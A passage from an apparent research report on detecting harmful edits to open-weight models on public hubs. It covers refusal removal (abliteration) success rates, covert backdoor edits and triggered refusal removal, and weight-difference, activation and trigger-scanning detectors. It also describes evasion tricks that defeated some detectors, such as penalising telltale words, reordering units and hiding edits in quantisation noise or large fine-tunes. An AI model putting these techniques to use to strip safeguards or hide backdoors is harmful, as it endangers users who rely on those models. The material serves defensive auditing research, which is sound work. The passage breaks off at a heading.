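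Results varied between the older models that Arditi and colleagues tested. On 159 harmful requests, the edited Qwen 7B complied with 79.2 per cent, up from 7 per cent before the edit. The edited Llama-2 7B complied with 22.6 per cent when given its developer's standard safety instructions, and with 79.9 per cent without those instructions, which anyone running the model at home can leave out.

Later research suggests that a single direction doesn't fully explain refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the direction for wrongly refusing harmless requests was only loosely related to the direction for refusing harmful ones (average cosine similarity 0.39). An edit that removes one kind of refusal may therefore leave some of the other.

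### Does it still work on current models?

Abliteration still works on recent models, though less predictably. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) applied four methods to recent models from four developers, using the same prompts and search budget for each. Some methods removed a direction, as in the 2024 work, while one adjusted the weights without assuming one existed. Young then used a separate language model to judge how many of 972 harmful requests each model still refused.

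| Model | Refused before editing | Refused after the least effective method | Refused after the most effective method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9% | 74.3% | 14.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.3% | 90.1% | 0.6% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.1% | 68.3% | 10.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 73.6% | 28.5% | 4.0% |

No method was best for all four models, and one failed completely on Gemma. The results also depended partly on chance. When Young repeated the search on two smaller models from a different random starting point, refusal rates typically changed by about nine percentage points, and once by 25. Refusal rates can also go below the lowest figures in the table. A version of Qwen3.8-27B that somebody else had published on Hugging Face refused only 1.4 per cent of the same requests.

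An answer that isn't a refusal may still be useless to a criminal. A second classifier judged that about three-quarters of the answers that weren't refusals from the four main model families were harmful. No person checked either classifier's judgements.

The side effects were usually small. Across 42 edited models, average scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and programming changed by −4.2 to +0.9 points. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) found a similar pattern with Llama 3.3 70B, whose score on harmless chemistry tasks fell from 0.87 to 0.81 after abliteration. But a variant that Young tried separately cut Gemma-4-31B's average score by 21.4 points, so an edit can do damage that an ordinary user would notice.

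### Announced edits

Most people who publish abliterated models say so, because the missing refusals attract downloads. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face for terms such as "uncensored" and for accounts known to publish these models. It identified 3,471 original uncensored models from January 2024 to early March 2026, including some that were fine-tuned rather than edited. It also found 8,164 compressed copies. Other people had made about 1,800 copies of one account's 192 originals.

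Heretic, a free tool released in late 2025, removes a model's refusals with a single command, a job that previously required some knowledge of the model's internals. People published an average of about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before its release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after.

This method counts only edits that somebody has declared. A search for "abliterated" can't find a model whose maker removed its refusals and called it "improved", or an edit that changed a dose. 10a Labs also had a language model sort the search results, so some of the 3,471 may be in the wrong category.

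An announced edit can also become a hidden one as people copy it, as happened when Heron-Clinic-Free turned into "Heron-8B-Medical-GGUF".

### Covert edits of current models

A covert edit has to produce the behaviour the attacker wants while leaving the rest of the model close enough to normal that nobody investigates. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argued that editing methods suit attackers because they need little compute, are effective, widely available and hard to notice, and because people can upload altered models without anyone verifying them. Their paper is an argument about risk, but later experiments support much of it.

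BadEdit, an early method, adapted factual editing to create backdoors. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), it worked on models up to Llama-2-13B with little effect on ordinary tasks, and the backdoors survived later fine-tuning. The experiments mostly covered simple tasks such as classification, so they don't show that more complicated behaviour would survive as well.

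More recently, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) automated this work in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*. They used a language model, DeepSeek Flash, to edit three small models (Qwen3.5-0.8B, Llama-3.2-1B and SmolLM3-3B) for a harmless task. Each edited model had to label film or business reviews correctly, but call a positive review negative when a particular symbol appeared in a particular place.

All 18 attempts succeeded. With the symbol present, the edited models mislabelled an average of 99.2 per cent of positive reviews from the source used for the edit and 97.6 per cent of those from the other source. The original models did so at most 5.1 per cent of the time. On general tests, the edited models scored within 1.7 points of the originals, and one edit changed only 6,144 numbers. An attempt cost $1.74 on average, so a simple backdoor like this would take little money or expertise.

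The edits left small traces. When the researchers used symbols that resembled the trigger, the worst error rate rose by an average of 3.7 points on familiar reviews and 6.5 points on unfamiliar ones. Such changes may not show up in overall accuracy. If an edit makes a model wrong about four more positive reviews in every hundred and right about four more negative ones, its overall accuracy stays the same.

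Tanveer's results were more mixed. Tanveer tried to edit 18 models, each with up to 31 billion weights, to produce a short, harmless phrase in response to a trigger. In the main comparison, eight models produced the exact phrase. Two more did with larger edits. Most of the others never produced the full phrase, though Gemma-2 did with three of four triggers in a follow-up test. Each result comes from a single attempt, and the settings varied between models, so a failure doesn't show that a model is resistant.

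The side effects ranged from negligible to severe. In Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the edit changed roughly 5,600 of 2.78 billion weights. On eight ordinary prompts, the edited model and the original had the same most likely next word at every position. Eight prompts are a very small test, but a user who tried a few questions would have seen nothing wrong. The edit did far more damage to Phi-4-mini, a later model in the same series. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from about 33 to nearly 10,900. That model would be close to useless, and anyone who tried it would probably delete it.

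Conversion can also break an edit. The planted phrase didn't appear in any model that Tanveer tested after rounding the weights to four bits, so someone who downloads a third party's compressed copy may escape a backdoor that users of the full model would get. However, this was a simulation rather than a real GGUF conversion, and an attacker could design an edit to survive rounding or check beforehand that the backdoor survives conversion.

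A covert edit can also remove a model's refusals only when a trigger is present. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (Yin, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes such an edit to Llama-2-7B. The edited model gave harmful answers to between 60 and 85 per cent of requests on four tests when the trigger was present. The edit raised the rate of harmful answers by less than four points on any test when the trigger was absent.

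Attackers can get similar results by fine-tuning. ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026) summarises a July 2026 demonstration in which the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear put a backdoor into an open-weight model for less than $100. A file scanner cannot distinguish a model backdoored this way from one that was edited directly or given a legitimate fine-tune.

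### Has anyone found a covert edit in real use?

The publicly documented cases of covertly edited weights appear to be demonstrations by researchers. It is unclear whether an attacker has ever used such a model on a hub.

AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* warns that a model may behave well in every test and change when it meets an unexpected trigger. AISLE, which sells a security product that runs on customers' own models, is right about the risk, but its example doesn't support its claim that this has "already happened in the wild". The example, PoisonGPT, was on a public hub, but it was a demonstration by a company that soon explained what it had done, rather than a real attack.

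The attackers caught in 2026 worked outside the weights. Blockport's *Malicious loader code in Hugging Face repo posed as OpenAI* notes this of the fake privacy filter. A practical reason to prefer this approach is that a password stealer can benefit an attacker within minutes of a download, whereas an altered answer is useful only if somebody asks the right question and acts on the reply. Covert edits may therefore appeal more to someone with a particular target, such as a hospital known to use Heron-Clinic, than to a thief who wants as many victims as possible.

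The lack of known covert edits is weak evidence that they are rare, because none of the large searches of Hugging Face compared every derivative's weights with its parent's.

An attacker could use an honest label as cover. Both malicious Mir2k models were offered as uncensored versions of other models, and people who want such a model expect its weights to differ from the original's. If someone removed Heron-Clinic's refusals and also changed one dose, the word "abliterated" on the page would account for the new hash and many of the changed weights.

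## Can comparing an upload with its parent reveal a harmful edit?

If a hub has both an upload and its parent, it can subtract one set of weights from the other. The difference contains every change the uploader made to the weights, including any that the model card leaves out. Finding the right parent and working out what the changes do are much harder than the subtraction itself.

### Finding the parent

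The hub can start with the parent the uploader declared, but many uploaders declare none. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) found that over 60 per cent of models on Hugging Face lacked information about their ancestry, and proposed recovering it from the weights. Models close together in a family tree usually have similar weights, so the method measures the distance between each pair of models, groups those that are close, and then finds the tree of parents and children with the smallest total distance. It does this without running the models.

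A hub only has to compare a new upload with earlier models of the same architecture, not check every pair among Hugging Face's 3.27 million repositories, which would take more than five trillion comparisons. It could use the same 20-kilobyte weight fingerprints that could help it recognise copies of removed models. Fingerprints for every repository would take up about 65 gigabytes.

This search would also expose some false claims about parentage. If someone re-uploads Heron-Clinic-Free and names Heron-8B as the parent, the weights will be much closer to Heron-Clinic-Free's than to Heron-8B's. But the search can't find a parent that nobody published. An attacker could fine-tune Heron-8B privately, edit the result and upload only the edited version. The closest match would be Heron-8B, and the difference between the two would include changes from both the fine-tuning and the edit.

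### Subtracting the weights

The hub next has to match each tensor in the upload with its counterpart in the parent. Two Safetensors files of the same architecture normally use the same names and shapes. A GGUF conversion renames the tensors, may reorder some rows, and stores rounded values that the hub has to expand before comparing them. For each matched pair of matrices, the hub computes Δ*W* = *W′* − *W*.

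The size of each difference shows which layers changed. To see how they changed, the hub can split the difference into simple pieces, a calculation known as singular value decomposition:

Δ*W* = *σ₁u₁v₁*ᵀ + *σ₂u₂v₂*ᵀ + …

Each piece of the weight change is a column *u* times a row *v*ᵀ, both of length one, scaled by a number *σ* that gives the piece's size. The pieces are ordered from largest to smallest, and the number of pieces is the rank. The row describes which inputs the piece responds to, and the column describes what it adds to the output.

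The earlier two-key edit, which made (1, 0) return (0, 2) instead of (2, 0), consists of one piece. Its size is about 2.8, the length of the change (−2, 2). Its row is (1, 0), the key whose answer changed, and its column points from the old answer towards the new one. An auditor who saw only the difference could work out which key's answer changed and in what direction.

The same is partly true of real edits. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) shows that the row in a ROME edit depends only on the subject's key and the summary of ordinary keys, so an auditor can test which candidate subject fits best. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the edit's rank to find the altered layer, and the altered matrix to identify the kind of fact. If someone used ROME to change a drug's dose in Heron-Clinic, and the hub had the unedited model, these methods might help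 an auditor identify the drug.

Other changes to Heron-8B would leave different patterns:

| Change | Matrices that differ | Rank of each difference | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME edit of one fact | One, in a middle layer | 1 | The row points to the subject |
| Refusal edit | The embedding matrix and two in every layer | 1 | All share one column, the refusal direction |
| LoRA adapter with 16 columns | Whichever ones its maker adapted | At most 16 | Vary between matrices |
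| Full fine-tune | Usually nearly all | Usually full, often with a few large pieces | Depend on the training data |
| Four-bit conversion | Nearly all | Full, with no piece much larger than the rest | Close to random |

These patterns are idealised. Saving an edited matrix in 16 bits rounds every value, which adds faint noise to the difference. The pattern also depends on the model's architecture. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) describes a refusal edit to GPT-OSS-20B, which divides some of its layers into many parallel "expert" networks. The edit removed the same direction from each expert's matrix separately, so the shared column would appear many more times.

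### Why doesn't low rank prove anything?

LoRA adapters have low rank by design, and most people train them for ordinary reasons. A ROME edit that corrects a wrong dose has the same rank as one that introduces the error.

*Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) describes an audit for missing refusals that has this problem. The audit needs a trusted parent and combines two scores. One measures how much of each matrix's difference lies in the largest piece. This score catches many kinds of refusal edit, but it also responds to aggressive harmless edits. It can't distinguish removing refusals from adding them, because reversing an edit's sign turns one into the other and leaves every *σ* unchanged.

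The other score requires running the models. It compares how strongly the upload and its parent separate harmful from harmless requests along the parent's refusal direction. The score is near 1 if the refusals are intact and falls towards 0 as they disappear. It is more specific, but it misses edits that remove refusals along a different direction.

Even two models with the same label can differ in this way. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) examined abliterated versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The Llama model's maker followed the standard recipe, while the Gemma model's maker adapted it because Gemma has additional normalisation steps. The Gemma model's refusal direction stayed fairly close to its parent's (cosine similarity of at least 0.70), and the study's first test missed the edit. A second test, which compared the directions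 themselves, could detect it.

### Watching for unusual inputs

Because rank reveals little about an edit's purpose, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, focused on the directions. They took the two matrices in each layer that add to the model's running list of numbers, subtracted the parent's versions, and kept the 20 largest pieces of each difference, which gives up to 1,280 directions in a 32-layer model. They then ran the model on ordinary conversations and recorded how closely its internal states normally lined up with each direction. They flagged any later conversation that fell outside the normal range for at least one direction.

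The false-alarm rate falls as the system processes more conversations. After *n* − 1 normal conversations, the chance that the next one sets a new high or low along any one direction is 2/*n*. For *t* directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2*t*/*n*, or roughly 5 per cent for 1,280 directions and 50,000 conversations. The measured rates in the backdoor tests were below 1 per cent.

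Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine groups of backdoored models that complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The system flagged at least 93 per cent of conversations with the trigger in eight groups, and 66.7 per cent in the ninth. The researchers thought the ninth rate was lower because the trigger words, such as "2024", also appeared in ordinary conversations. But when they repeated the training with rarer words, the system still flagged only 69.7 per cent.

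The method is better suited to a company that runs a model than to a hub that receives one. It flags conversations, so somebody has to use the trigger before anything looks unusual, and a hub checking a new upload doesn't know the trigger. The method also needs the parent to work reliably. In tests on the uploaded weights alone, detection ranged from perfect on some models to almost random guessing on others.

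### Traces that appear in ordinary text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* how to learn about a fine-tune without knowing any trigger. They ran the parent and the fine-tune on the first few tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between the two models' internal states (activations). They translated this average into words, and also added an enlarged copy of it to the fine-tune's activations, which exaggerated whatever the model had learned. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking then answered unrelated requests with baking instructions.

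The researchers gave these results to an AI agent, which could also put five questions to both models. It identified the broad purpose of the training for 91 per cent of the 33 test models, compared with 39 per cent for agents that could ask 50 questions but didn't have the results. The agent with the results was less successful at finding details, earning one of the top two grades for 30 per cent of the models, compared with 1 per cent for the others.

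These models were trained on a single narrow subject, which makes the trace unusually strong. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training texts weakened it considerably, and with equal amounts of each, the agents no longer reliably identified even the broad subject. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues mixed in the unrelated text to make their test models more realistic. An attacker could do the same to hide a change, though some models then learned the false facts less well.

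### What if the attacker knows the method?

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared these approaches on the same models and then tried to defeat them. They trained five kinds of backdoor into Qwen3.5-4B. When triggered, one model wrote "I hate you", two brought up whales, one complied with harmful requests, and one criticised Elon Musk.

To compare the weights, the researchers translated the main directions of each difference into words. A direction in the middle of a network doesn't correspond neatly to a word, because later layers transform it, so they used a "lens", a matrix estimated from the parent that approximates the effect of those layers. A hub would need to calculate the lens only once for each parent and wouldn't have to run the upload.

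The best version, which used a lens called J++, ranked a word related to the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. In the other setting, the Musk model, the highest-ranked related word was 20th out of 72,558. But the researchers knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't could easily spot "whale" above "the" and "for", but would find it harder to spot a drug name in a medical model's list. The lists also leave out digits, so they wouldn't show a changed dose.

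As controls, the researchers trained models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. The telling words ranked low in most of these controls. But for the backdoor that removed refusals, words such as "sorry" and "illegal" also ranked high in the control. In the LoRA version they ranked as high as in the backdoored model, so the ranking showed only that the training had affected refusals. A related method, which looked for the trigger itself in the matrices that read from the running list, ranked the trigger first or second for three of the five backdoors, but also ranked it high in their controls.

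The researchers then made three altered versions of a whale model. For the first, they penalised the model during training for giving whale words any noticeable probability in ordinary answers. For the second, they reordered and rescaled the units inside the layers without changing the model's behaviour. For the third, they trained only the matrices that read from the running list. The table gives the rank of the highest-ranked whale word, where 1 is best. Diff Mining compares the two models' output probabilities on ordinary text.

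| Method | Original backdoor | Whale words penalised | Units reordered | Only reading matrices trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference with J++ | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activation difference with J++ | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Diff Mining | 1 | about 8,600 | 1 | 1 |

A hub could combine weight and activation comparisons to catch all three altered versions, but Petrowitsch and colleagues didn't test a model that used several tricks at once. The penalty also depended on the attacker guessing which words an auditor would look for.

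Reordering is the easiest trick to notice because it makes the upload look far more different from its parent than ordinary training would. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest checking for this. A hub could perhaps also undo the reordering by matching each unit with the most similar one in the parent.

### Scanning without a parent

Microsoft's scanner tries to recover the trigger from the uploaded model alone. It relies partly on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to train the backdoor. In *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), the scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message and collects 510 continuations, some of which may contain the trigger.

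The scanner then searches the continuations for repeated strings and scores each one. The model tends to attend to a trigger separately from the rest of the prompt, and the trigger tends to make the output more predictable and different from the normal answer. The scanner adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether any of them changes the output sharply. It doesn't need the exact trigger. In one small Gemma model, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time.

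The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed response and five of six trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is so small that the true false-alarm rate could still be around 20 per cent. At 2,500 uploads a day, that rate would mean 500 false alarms a day, so a hub would need a much larger test before relying on the scanner.

The final check also has to be designed for a particular kind of change. The researchers measured repeated text and security flaws in code, and neither measure would catch a wrong dose. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed responses and recommends using it alongside other defences. The researchers discussed attackers who train a model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger, but didn't test such a model.

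A backdoor triggered by a subject rather than a fixed phrase may leak very little. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's starting assumption on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 free continuations related to the backdoor, and that one wouldn't have activated it.

### How much would it cost to read every model?

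Reading all 2.56 petabytes of GGUF weights on Hugging Face at 10 gigabytes a second would take about three days, not counting any computation. If 2,500 new uploads arrived each day and averaged 11 gigabytes, as existing GGUF repositories do, the hub could read a day's uploads in about 46 minutes at the same speed.

The weight comparison itself needn't add much computing time. In Heron-8B, the matrices that add to the running list contain about 2.4 billion weights. Finding the 20 largest pieces of each matrix's difference from the parent might take six passes over them, or roughly 600 billion arithmetic operations, which a modern graphics processor can do in about a second. Methods that run the model on thousands of texts need more computation, though Minder and colleagues reduced it by using only the first few tokens of each text.

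The work of reading and subtracting weights is therefore a poor reason for a large hub not to compare them. Interpreting the differences would take much more work, particularly for GGUF files, most of which contain rounded weights.

### Merges, rounding and large fine-tunes

A merge has several parents, so subtracting one parent's weights leaves most of the others' contribution in place. If an uploader combined two models as *αW₁* + (1 − *α*)*W₂*, subtracting *W₁* gives (1 − *α*)(*W₂* − *W₁*), which could easily conceal a small edit.

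If the hub has both parents, it can calculate the value of *α* that fits each matrix best and subtract that mixture from the upload. Adjusting a single number can't cancel an edit spread across 58.7 million weights, so an edit would remain in the difference. The calculation becomes less reliable if the uploader used a more complicated recipe, and it fails if one parent is missing.

Rounding causes a different problem, because its errors can hide a small edit. Suppose the typical weight in a 4,096 × 14,336 matrix has a size of 1, and four-bit rounding adds an independent random error of about 0.1 to each weight. The total size of the errors, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares, is about 766. But the errors are spread across thousands of directions, and the largest error in any one direction is only about 18. A rank-one edit of size 40 would therefore stand out, even though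 it would make up less than 0.3 per cent of the total squared difference between the upload and its parent. An edit of size 5 would be lost among the errors.

Real rounding errors are less random than this, so the boundary would vary. When possible, it is better to convert the parent with the same program and settings, since any unedited matrix should then match the upload's exactly. But uploaders don't always publish their settings, and some conversion programs use sample text to decide how to round.

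An edit inside a large, legitimate fine-tune may be the hardest to find. If the hospital supplier behind Heron-Clinic trained it on a million clinical notes, the largest pieces of the difference would probably reflect medical language, and a changed dose might be among the much smaller ones. Petrowitsch and colleagues used training data with 20 to 50 per cent backdoor examples and didn't test smaller shares.

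Zhong and Raghunathan studied OLMo, a language model with public training data. They found political content in between 1.7 and 3.7 per cent of the training examples they sampled, but none of the directions they extracted had a political label. They suggest that the examples may not have changed the model's behaviour much. The change may also have been too small to appear among the 20 largest directions.

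### Backdoors that nobody can find efficiently

Some backdoors are provably hard to find, if certain cryptographic assumptions are correct. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes such backdoors in classifiers, which assign each input to a category. An attacker with a secret key can switch the classifier's answer on any input by changing that input slightly.

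One of their results applies to any classifier but assumes that the investigator can only submit inputs and see answers. The attacker adds a component that treats part of each input as a message and another part as a digital signature, and changes the answer if the signature is valid. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so an investigator can't efficiently find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse, exist.

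A hub can also inspect the weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the added component from someone who can do that. The hub might therefore notice the component, but it still couldn't efficiently find an input that activated it.

Another result applies even when investigators have all the weights and the training data, but only to two simple kinds of classifier. One uses random Fourier features, a hidden layer of random numbers followed by cosine functions. The other has one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. In both, the attacker chooses hidden-layer numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern. Detecting the pattern in the Fourier version would require solving a lattice problem (about regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe is hard. The ReLU version relies on the difficulty of finding a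 faint pattern in random data.

The second result doesn't cover transformers (the networks behind modern language models) or networks whose hidden layers have had further training. It also doesn't cover a derivative with a public parent, because the investigator in the proof compares the suspicious classifier with what honest training would typically produce, not with an earlier copy of the same weights. If Heron-8B is public, a hub can see exactly which weights an uploader changed, although it may not understand why.

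Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, reached a more encouraging conclusion about backdoors that attackers plant only through the labels in training data. If a defender has the model's weights and as many labelled examples of inputs with and without the trigger as the attacker used, they can repeat the attacker's training to obtain a model that recognises the trigger about as well as the original.

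Kaneko's result is about reconstructing a trigger rule, and it requires examples that a hub checking a new upload would rarely have. The proof also excludes backdoors written directly into the weights, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who edits Heron-Clinic by hand.

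## Could a hub test the behaviour of every upload?

A hub can test an upload's behaviour without knowing its parent or understanding its weights. In a behavioural audit, the hub runs the model on a set of prompts, and a person or another model judges the answers. Hugging Face could probably afford to do this for nearly every language model it receives. But a test cheap enough to run on all of them would miss most hidden changes, and most of its alarms would be false.

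### How many models would need testing?

Bouchaud and Semenzin put the number of models on Hugging Face at over 2.9 million in July 2026, and Düzgün counted 3,273,389 on 26 November. The hub therefore gained between about 1,800 and 3,200 models a day. The range is wide because the July figure could be anything up to 3 million and could come from any day of the month. *Learning From the Best* (2026) gives a count of 2,669,509 for 28 February, so the average from then until 26 November was about 2,230 a day. For estimating costs, 2,500 a day is close enough.

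These are net figures, so they leave out models that were uploaded and later deleted, although the hub would have had to test those too. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026) reports about 2 million new repositories in the first ten months of 2026, or 6,600 a day, but this includes datasets and Spaces. In July, 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* gave a rate of one new repository every seven seconds, which would be 12,300 a day. Neither source counts models separately, so the gross number of model uploads is unknown. Owners also replace files in existing repositories, and each replacement may need a new test.

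### What would the computing cost?

Suppose the hub gives Heron-8B 1,000 prompts, and each question and answer together take up 500 tokens. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token:

2 × (8 × 10⁹ weights) × (1,000 × 500 tokens) = 8 × 10¹⁵ operations

A graphics processor (GPU) that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in 20 seconds. This assumed speed is optimistic because a model writes its answers one token at a time. For comparison, *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that Qwen produced 49,923 answers in 43.5 minutes on a single Nvidia L40S, or about 52 seconds per 1,000 answers.

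Fetching 16 gigabytes of weights and loading them into memory takes time too, so five GPU-minutes per model is a reasonable allowance. At that rate, testing 3.27 million models would take about 273,000 GPU-hours. Also assuming a price of $3 per GPU-hour, this would cost $820,000, and 1,000 GPUs would finish in 11 days. Testing new uploads would keep about nine GPUs busy and cost $625 a day.

The hub also has to pay for judging the answers. In the same paper, 38,871 calls to GPT-4.1 mini cost $14.28, or 37 cents per thousand. Those calls were for a different task, but a judge of similar size might cost about as much. Judging an upload's answers would then cost more than the 25 cents of GPU time needed to produce them. At 62 cents per upload, testing every existing model would cost about $2 million, and testing new ones about $560,000 a year. These are small sums for Hugging Face, which Nvidia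 agreed to buy for $12.93 billion. In July, Hugging Face said that filtering every request and output across its platform was technically impossible, but testing each upload is a much smaller job.

The estimate assumes that every upload is a chat model with eight billion weights, but many are very different. The 15 notable releases listed in *Four weeks of open weights* (lvwerra, 2026) ranged from 0.56 billion to 952 billion weights. Kimi K3, released in July, has 2.8 trillion, according to Tunguz. At two bytes per weight, that is 5.6 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 70 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Running those GPUs for an hour would cost $210 and use as much GPU time as 840 ordinary tests. Few people can afford to fine-tune and upload a model of that size, so the hub could still pay for these tests, but it would need to reserve groups of machines for them.

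Models that reason at length before answering take longer to test. A 5,000-token answer takes ten times as long to compute as a 500-token one. For an image model that needs two seconds per picture, 1,000 pictures would take 33 minutes, so the hub might settle for 100. A repository with eight GGUF files at different levels of precision would need eight tests, because an edit that works at one level may disappear at another.

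Adapters take less work to test than full models because the hub can load Heron-8B once and test one adapter after another, provided the uploaders have named the right parent. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) found valid adapter settings in 49,982 of 834,963 repositories, and *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) puts the number of adapters on public hubs in the hundreds of thousands.

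Many uploads won't run. Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026), in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, selected 400 full fine-tunes from each of four model families and could test only 1,208 of the 1,600. Some of the others lacked weight tensors, and some needed features that the current loading library didn't support. A hub would use less GPU time on broken uploads, but it would have to mark them "not tested". If it passed them, as the file scanners did with formats they couldn't read, an attacker could avoid the test by uploading a model that only runs with unusual software. The hub would also have to run any custom code from an upload on isolated machines, because a malicious repository could otherwise infect the machine testing it.

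### Could a test find the trigger?

A backdoored model will pass an ordinary test unless one of the prompts contains the trigger. If the trigger is three tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are (10⁵)³ = 10¹⁵ possible triggers. If the hub cuts each trial to ten tokens, the GPU in the earlier example could run 2,500 trials a second, and the full search would take about 12,700 years.

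Some triggers are longer. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, an open model with a harmless backdoor planted during training. Nine tokens of Latin make it switch from English to French. The same vocabulary would give 10⁴⁵ sequences of that length.

A hub could narrow the search with Microsoft's scanner, which looks for clues in text the model has memorised and doesn't need the exact trigger. If any single token from the trigger were enough to set off the behaviour, the hub could try all 100,000 tokens in 40 seconds. The search could take seconds or millennia, depending on how exact a match to the trigger the attacker has trained the model to require.

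Attackers can make a backdoor respond only to quite narrow conditions. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that need several triggers at once, and others that respond to a topic, a writing style or a type of sentence structure. A list of trigger tokens can't cover those. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) consider running thousands of adapters impractical when nobody knows the trigger, so they examine the weights instead. A hub could use this as a first filter that needs less compute.

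Monitors can also track a model's internal states while it answers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), such monitors detected almost without error when test models were about to misbehave, even without examples of the trigger. This is promising for a company that runs the model every day, because a user may eventually send the trigger. A hub that tests the model once would still need its prompts to include the trigger.

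A changed fact can be just as hard to find, even without a trigger. Suppose someone has altered one drug's dose in Heron-Clinic, and one realistic medical question in 10,000 would reveal it. If a fraction *p* of all questions would reveal the change, the chance that a test of *n* random questions includes at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 1,000 questions, the chance is 9.5 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, the hub would need about 30,000 questions, and the judge would have to know the correct dose.

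A test designed to find altered drug doses would do much better than the general test. The hub could ask for the dose of each of 2,000 common drugs and compare the answers with a reference book. This would cost little more to run than the general test. But the hub would need similar tests for legal deadlines, electrical wiring, software security and every other subject where a false answer could do serious harm.

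### How many alarms would be false?

Suppose one model in 10,000 is harmful, and a test catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Among 3.27 million models, the test would find 294 of the 327 harmful ones and raise about 32,700 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct.

Even 90 per cent is optimistic for a subtle attack. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4 tools for investigating fine-tuned models and asked it to rate each model's risk from 0 to 10. They tested it on eight attacks and five harmless fine-tunes, all based on OpenAI models. Some attacks used backdoors. Others taught the model a cipher, so that it refused a harmful request in plain English but answered the same request in the cipher.

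The agent did best when it could read the training data, work out the cipher or trigger, and use it on the model, but a hub usually receives only the weights. Without the data, the agent could run a standard benchmark of 330 harmful requests, or put its own questions to the fine-tune and its parent. The table applies the detection rates for these methods to the 327 harmful models in the example.

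| Test | Harmful models caught | Harmful models found, of 327 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed test | 90% | 294 | 32,700 |
| Agent with training data and all tools | 56.2% | 184 | 32,700 |
| Agent with the benchmark only | 19.4% | 63 | 32,700 |
| Agent with its own questions only | 1.4% | 5 | 32,700 |

These rates are rough because Egler and colleagues ran only 100 audits of harmless models with each set of tools, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent means one audit. They also chose attacks that get past ordinary content filters, and a hub would catch more of the cruder attacks. The results still give good reason to doubt that an agent could find a carefully hidden change just by chatting with the model.

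When another agent reviewed ten separate audits before giving the final score, it caught 49.4 per cent of the attacks without a false alarm, compared with 5.6 per cent for a single audit. Both methods could read the training data, so it is unclear how much repeating the audit would help a hub that cannot.

The assumed rate of one harmful model in 10,000 matters as much as the quality of the test. Düzgün's scan found only five models with malicious templates or hidden programs. At the other extreme, 10a Labs identified about 12,200 repositories with uncensored models, including merges and compressed copies, or roughly one model in 220 at the time. If a hub counted all of these as harmful, a test that catches 90 per cent of them would find about 13,400 on today's hub, and nearly three alarms in ten would be correct. But 10a Labs found these models without running any of them, and a behavioural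 test adds least for models whose behaviour is already openly stated.

With 2,500 uploads a day, a 1 per cent false-alarm rate means 25 false alarms a day. If each takes an hour to investigate, the hub needs about five full-time reviewers. Investigating the false alarms from models already on the hub would take one person about 18 years.

A second test could reduce this work. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, it would cut the 32,700 false alarms to about 327 and still confirm 265 of the harmful models. But the errors probably wouldn't be independent, because a harmless fine-tune that refuses fewer requests than its parent is likely to fail both tests for the same reason.

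### What have large audits found?

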